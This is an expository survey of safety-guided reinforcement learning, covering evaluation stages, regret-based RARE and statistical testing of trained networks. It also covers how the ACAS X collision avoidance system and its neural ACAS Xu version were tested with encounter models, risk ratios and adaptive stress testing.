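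The main baselines were ordinary deep Q-learning and a common variant that more often replays the steps with the largest prediction errors. Every method was trained for 110,000 episodes on Racetrack and 40,000 on MiniGrid.

When the measure $E$ was the return, evaluation stages reduced the variance of the return across the map by up to about 40%, and the average return rose slightly. When $E$ was the goal probability, its average rose on Maze and River, mostly because of the dead ends, but not on Barto-big, which has a simpler layout. On MiniGrid, both EID and EPR improved on the baselines.

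The results were weaker with other learning algorithms. Dueling deep Q-learning uses a network that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. On Maze, adding evaluation stages to this algorithm improved the goal probability in the dead ends but hardly changed the average goal probability. On MiniGrid, EID slightly lowered the average. Advantage actor-critic, which trains one network to act and another to judge its actions, failed on most of Maze with or without evaluation stages.

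The researchers trained several networks per method and reported the best, without stating how many they trained. The best result depends partly on luck, so a small difference between two methods in these comparisons may not show that one is better.

Meerkamp's results are more informative here, although the settings differ. Meerkamp ran each method with ten random seeds, starting every run from the same partly trained network, and averaged the results. The program measured the network after every 1,000 episodes. The table shows the average probability of reaching the goal from the cells that Meerkamp had marked as hard or interesting. The "best possible" values come from exhaustive model checking.

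| Map | Actions that fail | Ordinary training | Changed starts | Changed starts and replay | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | 50% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Ring | 50% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| Narrow alley | 10% | 32.9% | 74.1% | 75.4% | 79.8% |
| River | 50% | 46.1% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 89.2% |
| Maze | 10% | 59.8% | 86.5% | 84.8% | 96.0% |

The method helped most where ordinary training had left a large gap. Averaged over all cells, changing the starts raised the goal probability on Maze from 87.1% to 93.0% but made no real difference on Barto-big (95.8% and 95.7%). Adding prioritized replay helped on some maps and hurt on others. Meerkamp suspects that on Maze the replay concentrated so heavily on the hard cells that the network trained too little on the rest of the route.

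### What the measurements cost

Measurements that only guide training can be rough. Meerkamp used an error bound of 0.05 at 95% confidence, which requires 738 runs per cell by the Hoeffding bound. Maze has 606 starting cells, so one measurement required 447,228 runs. This took about 230 seconds on a 12-core processor, compared with about 40 seconds for the 1,000 training episodes between measurements.

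Gros and colleagues used the same error bound but measured only every 10,000 episodes. At Meerkamp's speeds, measuring would then take a little over a third of the total time. The networks with evaluation stages therefore use more computation than baselines trained for the same number of episodes. A stricter comparison would let the baselines train until they had used as much computing time.

### Regret: how much a region can still improve

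The goal probability can be low even where the network drives well. In the middle of Meerkamp's narrow alley, the car has to brake successfully five times in a row to get out, so even a perfect driver succeeds with probability only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Evaluation stages keep sending the network back there after it has learned all it can.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (2025; workshop version 2024), Gros, Müller and colleagues replaced the goal probability with regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the current one. Suppose the network reaches the goal with probability 0.58 from the alley, where 0.59 is possible, and 0.90 from an easier cell, where 0.99 is possible. The original rule gives the alley a weight of 0.62 and the easier cell 0.30. With regret, the weights are 0.21 and 0.29, so the easier cell gets more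 practice.

The best achievable result is normally unknown. The researchers substitute the best value that any earlier evaluation stage found for nearby states:

$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E(s).$$

If no earlier stage has measured a nearby state, $E_{\text{best}}$ is 1, so the network practices there. Where the network has driven equally badly at every stage, the best earlier value is as low as the current one, so the estimated regret is close to zero even though a better driver could achieve a much higher value.

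The new method, RARE, also removes the need for many start states. A car that always begins on the start line has only a few, so measuring from them gives little information about the rest of the track. RARE saves states that the car visits during training in an archive and later restarts episodes from them. It prefers states that are new to the network or where the network's value estimate jumps from one step to the next. Before each evaluation stage, RARE cuts the archive to a fixed size, 151 states on Maze, and runs DSMC from these and from the true start states.

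As before, one variant changes where episodes begin and the other changes what the network replays. The replay priority of a step whose episode began in $s_0$ is

$$\delta = \begin{cases}(1-\psi)\,(\hat R(s_0)+\epsilon_p)^{\alpha} & \text{if } s_0 \text{ is a true start state}\\ \psi\,(\hat R(s_0)+\epsilon_p)^{\alpha} & \text{if } s_0 \text{ comes from the archive.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\psi$ is the network's average result from the true start states, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. While the network is still failing at its real task, episodes from the true starts get most of the weight. As it improves, the weight shifts to the archive.

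On one example map, RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for ordinary deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that restarts from rarely visited states. RARE also did better than the baselines on Maze and on a larger map, Hansen-bigger, but roughly the same on River. On a MiniGrid task with a door and moving obstacles, ordinary deep Q-learning never found the goal, and RARE did better than Go-Explore. Removing the regret estimate from the variant that changes the starts made its results clearly worse on a specially designed map.

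The reported averages include only networks that reached the goal at least once. If half of a method's training runs failed completely, its average would describe only the other half. The researchers do not state how many networks they trained, so readers cannot tell how often each method failed.

### Robots with continuous controls

In the bachelor's thesis *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* at Saarland University, Scherer (2025) applied RARE to simulated robots with continuous sensor readings and controls. Scherer added it to two standard training algorithms, PPO and SAC, and tested two robots in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles. In the Circle task, the robot drives around a circle between walls as fast as it can. In the Goal task, it drives to one target after another. Touching a hazard ended the run.

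The results were mixed. On Circle, Scherer trained five networks per method. With PPO on the car-like robot at medium difficulty, the networks trained with RARE did slightly worse on average but varied less. The standard deviation of their survival probability was 0.06, compared with 0.22 without RARE. With SAC on the simpler robot at the highest difficulty, the networks trained without RARE survived almost every run, while those trained with it did considerably worse.

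On Goal, there was only one network per method. In one version, the robot received 5 points per target and lost 2.5 for a crash. At the highest difficulty, the car-like robot trained with PPO scored 1.30 points per run and survived 85% of runs. With RARE, it scored 5.58 but survived only 36%. These scores correspond to about 0.3 targets per run without RARE and 1.4 with it. Scherer suspects that the robot without RARE survived mainly because it did so little.

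These experiments do not show whether RARE can make such robots safer. Scherer used the return rather than the survival probability to guide training, so RARE did not target places where the robot was likely to crash. RARE also sorted archived states by the robot's position alone. In the Goal task the hazards move between episodes, so the same position can be safe in one episode and dangerous in the next.

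### Testing the finished network

Measurements that have guided training are not a valid test of the finished network, partly because the network keeps changing after them. In the Racetrack experiments of *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, training continues for another 10,000 episodes after the last evaluation stage.

Going back to the snapshot with the best measurement introduces the same bias as picking the safest-looking cell on a heat map. If ten snapshots all reach the goal from a certain cell with probability 0.90, and each is measured with 738 runs, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.917 on average. The bias is much smaller for an average over many cells, and with 606 cells like this one it is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

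Meerkamp chose snapshots this way, then retested each one with 26,492 new runs per cell. The average goal probability usually fell slightly, as expected. The table above uses the new runs.

The other experiments also ended with separate tests. Gros and colleagues tightened the error bound for the goal probability from 0.05 during training to 0.01 at the end, and so did the later RARE experiments. Scherer picked the snapshot with the highest training reward and tested it with at least 100 new runs, allowing an error of 0.1 in the survival probability. This error is too large to distinguish some of the methods. In one Goal experiment, the estimates were 0.71 for plain SAC and 0.70 and 0.62 for the two RARE variants.

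The final test also has to use the original mix of starts. In the example with three regions, the network reaches the goal in 66.7% of runs if all regions are equally likely, but the same network would reach it in only 49.7% under the new training mix. The training curve can therefore drop after an evaluation stage even if the network has not become worse.

If the network fails the final test and the engineers train it further, they need to use new runs for the next test and correct for the number of attempts. With the Bonferroni correction, a team that limits itself to five tests and wants 95% confidence overall can run each test at 99% confidence.

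## ACAS X: random aircraft encounters as a test

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If there is a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored a successor, ACAS X, in several versions. ACAS Xa, for airliners, issues the same vertical advisories as TCAS II. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also command turns.

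In the original design of ACAS X, the controller is a large table of numbers. Researchers tested both the Xu table and its later neural versions in a very large number of random encounters between two simulated aircraft. Several organizations had already used this method to evaluate TCAS in the 1980s and 1990s.

### From rules to a table of scores

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the rules that TCAS II follows. TCAS II extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then issues the weakest advisory in that direction that still keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

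Crews do not always behave as the rules assume. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. The other crew was following a TCAS advisory to descend, which the logic did not reverse.

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with an MDP whose actions are the advisories. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) lists five state variables for the vertical version: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Because $\tau$ summarizes the whole horizontal geometry, the table is small enough to compute. In the model, the intruder accelerates randomly and the pilot responds after a random delay. The penalty is large for a collision and small for issuing,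 strengthening or reversing an advisory.

Dynamic programming finds the expected total cost of each advisory $a$ in each state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s')\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $T$ is the transition function, as before. The value iteration that found the best Racetrack driver had to update every state many times. In this problem $\tau$ falls with every step, so the computation can start at $\tau = 0$, where the outcome is known, and work backward, filling the table in one pass. An early vertical table took about ten minutes to compute on a desktop and occupied 300 MB.

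Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an advisory. If the collision risk is 5% without an advisory and 2% with a climb, the expected penalty is 0.05 without an advisory and 0.03 with the climb, so the table leads to a climb advisory. If the risks are 2% and 1.5%, the expected penalty is lower without an advisory (0.02 against 0.025), so the system issues none. Raising the penalty for an advisory makes the system issue fewer advisories, usually with some loss of safety.

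In flight, the sensors don't measure the exact state, so ACAS X keeps a weighted set of possible states. It averages the penalty for each advisory over this set and picks the advisory with the lowest average. Suppose the intruder is above with probability 0.7 and below with probability 0.3. Maneuvering away from it has a penalty of 0.02 and maneuvering toward it has a penalty of 0.20, while waiting has a penalty of 0.07 in either case. The average penalty is then 0.074 for descending, 0.146 for climbing and 0.07 for waiting, so ACAS X waits for a better measurement.

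The Xu table for turns is much larger. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes it as having seven state variables and five possible outputs: no advisory, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Even after engineers shrank it by a factor of 180, the table held 600 million numbers and needed more than 2 GB. That was too much for certified aircraft computers, so researchers tried neural networks.

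### Building encounters from radar recordings

Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are so rare that recordings don't contain enough test cases. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore built an encounter model that generates new cases resembling the recorded ones. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the version for encounters in which both aircraft have transponders and at least one is normally in contact with air traffic control.

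The data came from more than 120 radars across the United States and covered the nine months ending in August 2008. A coarse search found 5.2 million possible encounters. Further filtering removed poor tracks, pairs in which both pilots flew by visual flight rules, formation flights, approaches to parallel runways and anything in airspace reserved for special uses, which left 411,867 encounters.

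Sixteen variables describe an encounter, including airspace class, speeds, turn rates, climb rates and miss distances. The researchers modeled them with a Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of probabilities that depend on only a few of the other variables. Estimating a probability for every combination of values would have required far more data than the radars supplied. A search algorithm chose the dependencies that best explained the data without making the network too complex.

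The airspace class, for example, depends only on altitude. Between 1,000 and 3,000 feet above the ground, 22,504 of 197,960 encounters were in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. The researchers add 1 to the count for each of the four classes so that none has probability zero. Class B therefore has probability 22,505/197,964, or 11.4%, at these altitudes.

To generate an encounter, a program does the following.

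1. Draw the altitude layer, then the airspace class, the types of aircraft, and their initial speeds, turn rates and climb rates, each from the table that fits the values drawn so far.
2. Draw the geometry of the closest approach: the angle between the two headings, whether the second aircraft is ahead or behind, and the horizontal and vertical miss distances.
3. For every second of flight, draw new turn and climb rates from a second Bayesian network, given the current ones.
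4. Fly each aircraft through its maneuvers separately. Then shift and rotate the two paths so that both aircraft arrive at the chosen geometry at the same moment, normally 40 seconds after the start.

Step 4 saves a lot of computing because two aircraft flying at random would almost never meet. The simulation continues for 10 seconds after the planned closest approach, since an advisory may delay the approach. If one aircraft is slowly overtaking the other, they may already be close 40 seconds before the planned closest approach, so the program starts the encounter earlier.

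The researchers checked the model on features it does not represent directly. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. Slow-closing encounters, which are known to be hard for TCAS, made up 0.34% of the recorded encounters and 0.56% of the generated ones. Both differences exceed three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The model is close to the recorded traffic but produces somewhat too many slow-closing encounters.

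### From encounters to flight hours

Most generated encounters would end safely without any collision avoidance system. Testers still have to include them, because an unnecessary advisory can send an aircraft into another's path. They use importance sampling to draw dangerous encounters more often, which reduces the number of runs needed.

The harmless encounters then carry much larger weights than the dangerous ones. If one encounter in 500 would end in an NMAC without the system, and the tester raises this share to one half in the test sample, each NMAC that the system causes in a harmless encounter counts as much as 499 NMACs that it fails to prevent.

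The result is a probability per encounter. Multiplying it by the number of encounters per flight hour, $\lambda_{\text{enc}}$, gives the rate of NMACs:

$$\lambda_{\text{NMAC}} = P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter}) \times \lambda_{\text{enc}}.$$

Kochenderfer and colleagues counted 406,728 encounters in about 18.2 million flight hours, or roughly one every 45 hours. If the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 0.0002 per encounter, an aircraft would have about one NMAC every 225,000 flight hours. The encounter rate is a national average, so a study of one busy airport would need its own. Collisions would be much rarer than NMACs, since Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision.

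### The risk ratio

The standard safety measure compares the same encounters with and without the system:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, without it})}.$$

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, reported a risk ratio of 3.60% for TCAS II and 1.48% for a prototype of ACAS X, using millions of encounters from the US model. If a set of encounters would produce 100,000 NMACs without any system, TCAS II would reduce them to 3,600 and the ACAS X prototype to 1,480, or 59% fewer than TCAS II.

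Of the 1,480 remaining NMACs, about 670 were ones that ACAS X failed to prevent. Its own advisories caused the other 810 or so, more than half the total, in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. Holland and colleagues note that analysts usually give these induced NMACs more attention than the unresolved ones.

Risk ratios from different studies are hard to compare. In 2012 Kochenderfer and colleagues reported 8.96% for TCAS and 4.80% for an earlier ACAS X. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots respond, which correspond to risk ratios of 12.5% and 1.6%. To tell which system is safer, researchers have to test both on identical encounters, with the same equipment and pilot behavior.

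### How often the system interrupts

A system can achieve a low risk ratio by issuing advisories all the time, but pilots would stop trusting it. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts happen during normal operations, about half of them when two aircraft pass safely with 500 feet of vertical separation. Testers therefore also count:

- **Alerts**, and separately the disruptive ones that require a climb or descent.
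- **Reversals**, where the system first advises one direction and then the opposite one.
- **Altitude crossings**, where a pilot has to pass through the other aircraft's altitude.
- **Split advisories**, where the system declares the conflict over and then issues another advisory in the same encounter.

Testers get most of these counts by replaying radar tracks of real encounters in which TCAS issued an alert. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, reproduces results that the FAA presented for TCAS II version 7.1 and a late prototype of ACAS Xa. The last four rows of the table below come from the replayed tracks.

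| Measure | Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability, US encounter model | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| NMAC probability, SAVAL set | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| NMAC probability, SA01 set | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Corrective alerts at 500 feet separation | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
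| Altitude crossings | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The comparison lists no confidence intervals, but they can be estimated by treating the NMAC counts as independent. If all encounters had equal weight, the first row would correspond to about 1,298 NMACs with TCAS II and 1,039 with ACAS Xa, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 26% for the reduction. For the SAVAL set, the interval is about 16% to 18%. Sampling error therefore does not explain the advantage of ACAS Xa. The larger reduction in SA01 comes from a much more dangerous set of encounters, in which NMACs with TCAS II are nearly 200 times as frequent as in the first row.

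The alert figures favor ACAS X because the replayed encounters are only those in which TCAS issued an alert. This leaves out encounters in which ACAS X would have issued an alert and TCAS would not. Recordings of all close encounters, or flights with ACAS X on board, would give a fairer count.

### Tuning the costs

According to Holland and colleagues, the developers used these measures to refine the table through nine versions over 15 months. They simulated each version, compared it with TCAS, looked at individual encounters that had gone badly, and changed the costs in the MDP before computing the next one.

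The first version of ACAS X was safer than TCAS but had nearly five times as many reversals. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still did not prevent the NMAC. The developers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. By the ninth version, ACAS X had about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS. It also went from 54% more altitude crossings than TCAS to 53% fewer.

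Early versions also ordered too many climbs and descents. The developers raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. This replaced many disruptive advisories with instructions to level off, which the pilots often intended to do anyway. ACAS X did slightly worse than TCAS on one measure. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often because it tended to start with a mild one.

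Changing costs did not solve the problem of approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly close together. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on these approaches. The MDP did not model them, so the developers made a separate table for them, which became part of a version called ACAS Xo.

Repeated tuning on the same recordings can inflate the final scores, as can picking the best snapshot of a Racetrack network. The encounter model avoids part of this problem because it can generate fresh encounters for every version. These encounters can't reveal a mistake in the model, though, and a table tuned to the model may do worse in real traffic. The developers also checked safety with a European encounter model.

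### What regulators accepted

According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS Xa team also tested the system in real flights, first in 279 scripted encounters during development and later in nine months of ordinary flights across the United States. The scripted flights revealed several performance problems, and the ordinary flights led to changes in the traffic warnings and the tracking software. These tests were too small to measure the risk of an NMAC. Even if the 279 encounters had been random and none had failed, they would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.1%.

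In 2018, RTCA, the US body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as a replacement for TCAS. As of October 2025, Katz and colleagues list RTCA DO-385A as the standard for ACAS Xa and FAA order TSO-C219 as the basis for approving units with ACAS Xa and Xo. The international rules in ICAO Annex 10 align with these standards. Airliners must still carry TCAS, and it will share the airspace with ACAS X for a long time.

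These standards cover a table, and regulators can fix its contents and lookup procedure in advance. Katz and colleagues write that certifying systems with neural networks will require new processes.

### Searching for likely failures

Random encounters produce few failures for engineers to study. Adaptive stress testing, a form of falsification, searches for failures and gives more weight to those that are likely under the encounter model. Without this weighting, the search could always produce a failure by making a pilot dive at another aircraft at the last moment.

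Lee and colleagues treated the search as a decision problem of its own. At each second, the search algorithm chooses a seed for the simulator's random number generator, and the seed determines how the pilots fly when they have no advisory to follow. This gives the algorithm control over the simulation without access to its internal state. It looks for the sequence of seeds with the highest total reward:

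$$G = \sum_t \log \rho_t + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if an NMAC occurs} \\ -d & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the likelihood of what happens at step $t$, $R_E$ is a bonus for finding an NMAC, and $d$ is the distance at closest approach. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the more probable of two paths to an NMAC scores higher. The penalty $d$ guides the search toward closer approaches before it has found an NMAC. The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and returns more often to beginnings that have led to high scores.

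The researchers searched from 100 random starts with two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of them. The algorithm tried 2,000 sequences from each start and kept the best, so this result does not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found no NMACs.

In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. An advisory to climb made sense when ACAS X issued it, but by the time the pilot responded, that aircraft was the lower of the two and climbed toward the other. Other failures involved fast turns, sudden vertical maneuvers, or a pilot who first moved against the advisory and then obeyed it. The researchers judged most of these combinations to be very unlikely in practice.

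With three aircraft, the search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 25 of 100 starts. Some of these revealed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair coordinates which aircraft goes up and which goes down, but in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The system then gave all three the same vertical speed, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem, and the teams for both systems were working on it.

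Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starts, they found 28 paths, from 10 different starts, on which only ACAS X had an NMAC. In the reverse search, they found 39 paths, from 22 different starts, on which only TCAS had one. Some ACAS X failures occurred because it is designed to alert later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary advisories, which leaves less time when the aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one TCAS failure, the system issued a split advisory after the aircraft had crossed horizontally and then turned back toward each other.

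The search could only find failures that the simulator allowed. The simulated sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed every advisory after a fixed delay of five seconds for the first advisory and three for later changes. The search therefore could not find failures caused by a faulty altitude reading or a crew that ignored the system.

### Pilots who do not respond

The assumption that pilots obey matters even more for the risk ratio. Holland and colleagues used a standard model of pilot response, but Kochenderfer and colleagues mention that pilots in the United States respond to TCAS advisories relatively rarely, and give this as a reason why leftover effects of TCAS in the radar data should not distort the encounter model much.

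A simple calculation shows how much this could change the comparison. Suppose that only one aircraft carries the system, that its pilot ignores 10% of advisories, and that an ignored advisory leaves the encounter as it would have been without the system. Taking the 2013 ratios as the values for obedient pilots, the risk ratio becomes

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0360 = 13.2\%$$

for TCAS and $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0148 = 11.3\%$ for ACAS X. The advantage of ACAS X shrinks from 59% to 14%, because most of the remaining NMACs now occur when nobody follows the advisory. Reducing unnecessary alerts may therefore improve safety in a way that a simulation with perfectly obedient pilots does not capture.

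An unmanned aircraft can respond automatically, which removes this uncertainty. If a remote pilot responds instead, the radio link adds a delay. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of the Global Hawk drone in which TCAS reduced the collision risk effectively when this delay was short.

### Traffic that the radars did not record

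The encounter model describes traffic in 2007 and 2008. If the number of aircraft in a region doubles and they move independently, each will have about twice as many encounters per hour. Testers can correct for this by changing $\lambda_{\text{enc}}$, and the risk ratio stays the same. But if new routes or smaller separations change the kinds of encounters, the risk ratio may change too, and testers need new data.

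Drones differ more from the recorded traffic. According to the 2008 report, the recordings contain few unmanned aircraft, if any, and the model should fit drones that file flight plans and follow air traffic control as manned aircraft do, but not those that controllers treat differently. The filters also removed every encounter below 1,000 feet above the ground. Airspace Encounter Models, a project that publishes such models, lists lower operating altitudes among the new considerations for unmanned flight.

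Some differences are easy to include. A tester can draw one aircraft's speed and turn rate from data on a particular drone, then draw the intruder's motion from the recorded traffic, conditional on those values. This makes the drone fly realistically but doesn't show how air traffic controllers or other pilots will react to it.

The Lincoln Laboratory researchers built separate models for aircraft without transponders, using more than 96,000 satellite-navigation tracks of gliders, balloons, skydivers and others. Pilots had uploaded many of these tracks for competitions. The tracks show how these aircraft fly but not how many are in the air, so testers can calculate a risk ratio for encounters with gliders but need other data to turn it into a rate per flight hour. There were too few recordings of air taxis to fit a model, so modelers have had to rely on expert judgment.

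## The neural network version of ACAS Xu

Julian and colleagues wanted to shrink the ACAS Xu table of turn advisories from more than 2 GB to below 120 MB to fit on older aircraft computers. They trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about 2.4 MB, then compared the networks with the table in millions of simulated encounters. The networks have not replaced the table. As of October 2025, Katz and colleagues still describe the logic of ACAS X as a table and neural compression as a research topic. But an early set of these networks became a standard test case for methods that prove properties of neural networks, so closely related controllers have been studied with both sampling and proof.

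### Training a network to copy the table

The table's seven state variables are the distance to the intruder $\rho$, the direction to the intruder $\theta$, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship $\psi$, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time $\tau$ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. "Clear of conflict" requires no turn, a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The table stores a score for each advisory in each of 120 million states, and ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the highest score.

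The first network took the seven variables as inputs and returned the five scores. It had six hidden layers and about 600,000 weights, a thousandth of the table's 600 million numbers. Training took four days on four graphics processors.

A network this small can't match every score, so it matters which errors it makes. Suppose the table gives clear of conflict a score of −1.0 and a weak left turn −1.2. If the network returns −0.85 and −1.35, both scores are off by 0.15 but the advisory stays the same. If it returns −1.15 and −1.05, both are still off by 0.15, but the advisory changes to a weak left turn. Ordinary training minimizes the squared error, which is the same in both cases.

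Julian and colleagues used an asymmetric loss instead. If $e$ is the predicted score minus the true one, the loss is

$$\ell(e) = \begin{cases} 4c\,e^2 & \text{if the advisory is the best one and } e < 0\\ c\,e^2 & \text{if it is not the best one and } e > 0\\ e^2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $c$ greater than 1. The factor 4 is there because each state has one best advisory and four others. With $c = 10$, the harmless pair of errors above costs 0.045 and the harmful pair 1.125.

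When trained with ordinary squared error, the network repeated the table's turn advisories in 72–74% of states. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%. Across all states, including those where the table advises no turn, the network differed from the table in 2.02%, or about 2.4 million states.

The network outputs a score for each advisory, although training it to output only the best one would have been simpler. ACAS Xu needs the scores because it averages them over several possible states when its sensors are uncertain and combines them when there are several intruders.

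### The first comparison

In 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was $1.546 \times 10^{-4}$ with the table and 18% lower, at $1.272 \times 10^{-4}$, with the network. The share of encounters with an alert fell from 55.5% to 53.1%, and the share with a reversal fell from 0.74% to 0.69%.

The network can do better than the table it copies because the table only has scores at grid points. Between grid points, the table-based system uses the nearest point, so its advisories change in jumps, while the network's scores change smoothly. These results were first published in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016), which shows one encounter in which this difference changed the outcome. Both systems advised a left turn, but the network did so sooner, and the ownship passed in front of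 the intruder. With the table, the ownship tried to turn back and pass behind the intruder, but too late.

How closely a controller matches the table also doesn't determine how safe it is. In the 2016 paper, the researchers tested several tables compressed by merging similar parts. One changed the best advisory in 6% of states, yet its NMAC probability was only $1.296 \times 10^{-4}$ because it alerted more often. They also warn that their encounter set concentrates on near misses, so the network may not reduce alerts in ordinary traffic.

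The network's main drawback was speed. Each call took about 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, 50 times as long as a table lookup, and longer on an aircraft's older hardware. With up to 30 intruders and several possible states for each, ACAS Xu may need hundreds of calls in the one second between advisories.

### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues first tried deleting the network's least important connections. Removing 60% of them doubled the errors, and the saving was still far from fiftyfold. They then split the task by previous advisory (five values) and by $\tau$ (nine values), and trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network has to run for each state. Each has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 weights, so the whole array needs about as much memory as the large network. The array runs 3% faster than the table.

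The researchers had meanwhile changed the table, because it issued too many split advisories. The second comparison used this updated table and 10 million encounters, so its figures can't be compared directly with those from the first. It covered three successive versions of the array:

| System | P(NMAC) | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.05% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
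| First array | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.68% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Penalty removed from training data | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 60.98% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Trained with online costs as well | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.13% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first array alerted less than the table and had 25% more NMACs. Part of the problem was that the table lowers the score of clear of conflict when the ownship is already under a turn advisory and straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other. This penalty is meant to keep the alert from ending too early. In one plotted set of states, the score drops from about 0 to −15 or less at the edge of the region where the penalty applies. A neural network computes a continuous function, and a small one can't reproduce such a sharp drop without making errors elsewhere.

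The penalty depends only on simple geometry, so the researchers took it out of the training data and applied it to the network's output. If $\mathbf r$ is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and $\mathbf v$ its relative velocity, the time and distance of closest approach are

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf r \cdot \mathbf v}{|\mathbf v|^2}, \qquad d = |\mathbf r + t\,\mathbf v|.$$

Suppose the intruder is 10,000 feet ahead and 3,000 feet to the left, and the two aircraft fly in opposite directions at 200 feet per second each. They will be closest in 25 seconds, when they are 3,000 feet apart, so the penalty applies. The penalty would not apply if the intruder were 5,000 feet to the left. This change reduced the NMAC probability by 15%.

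There were still too many reversals, which the researchers traced to the online costs. These are fixed adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight to let designers tune its behavior. One of them lowers the scores of the clear-of-conflict and weak-turn advisories after a strong turn, again to keep the alert from ending too early. The asymmetric loss had weakened this adjustment's effect by encouraging the network to exaggerate the gap between the best advisory and the others.

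For example, after a strong left turn, the table might assign −1.0 to clear of conflict and −1.5 to another strong left turn. An online cost of 1.0 lowers clear of conflict to −2.0, so the turn continues. If the network returns −0.7 and −1.9 for the same state, the same cost lowers clear of conflict to −1.7, which is still the higher score, so the turn stops.

The researchers solved this by applying the online costs before identifying the best advisory for the loss. The network still learned the original scores, but the loss now helped preserve the advisory ranking used in flight. The final array had slightly fewer NMACs than the table, as well as fewer alerts and split advisories, but 16% more reversals.

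### How certain the differences are

Julian and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the sampling error can be estimated. Suppose all 10 million encounters had equal weight and each system flew through its own independent sample. The probabilities then correspond to 1,472 NMACs for the table and 1,846 for the first array. The variance of a count of rare events is about equal to the count, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1472 + 1846} \approx 57.6$. The difference of 374 is therefore about 6.5 standard errors.

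| Compared with the table | Difference in NMACs | Standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First array | +374 | 6.5 | 18% to 33% more |
| Penalty removed | +92 | 1.7 | 1% fewer to 14% more |
| Final array | −21 | 0.4 | 9% fewer to 6% more |

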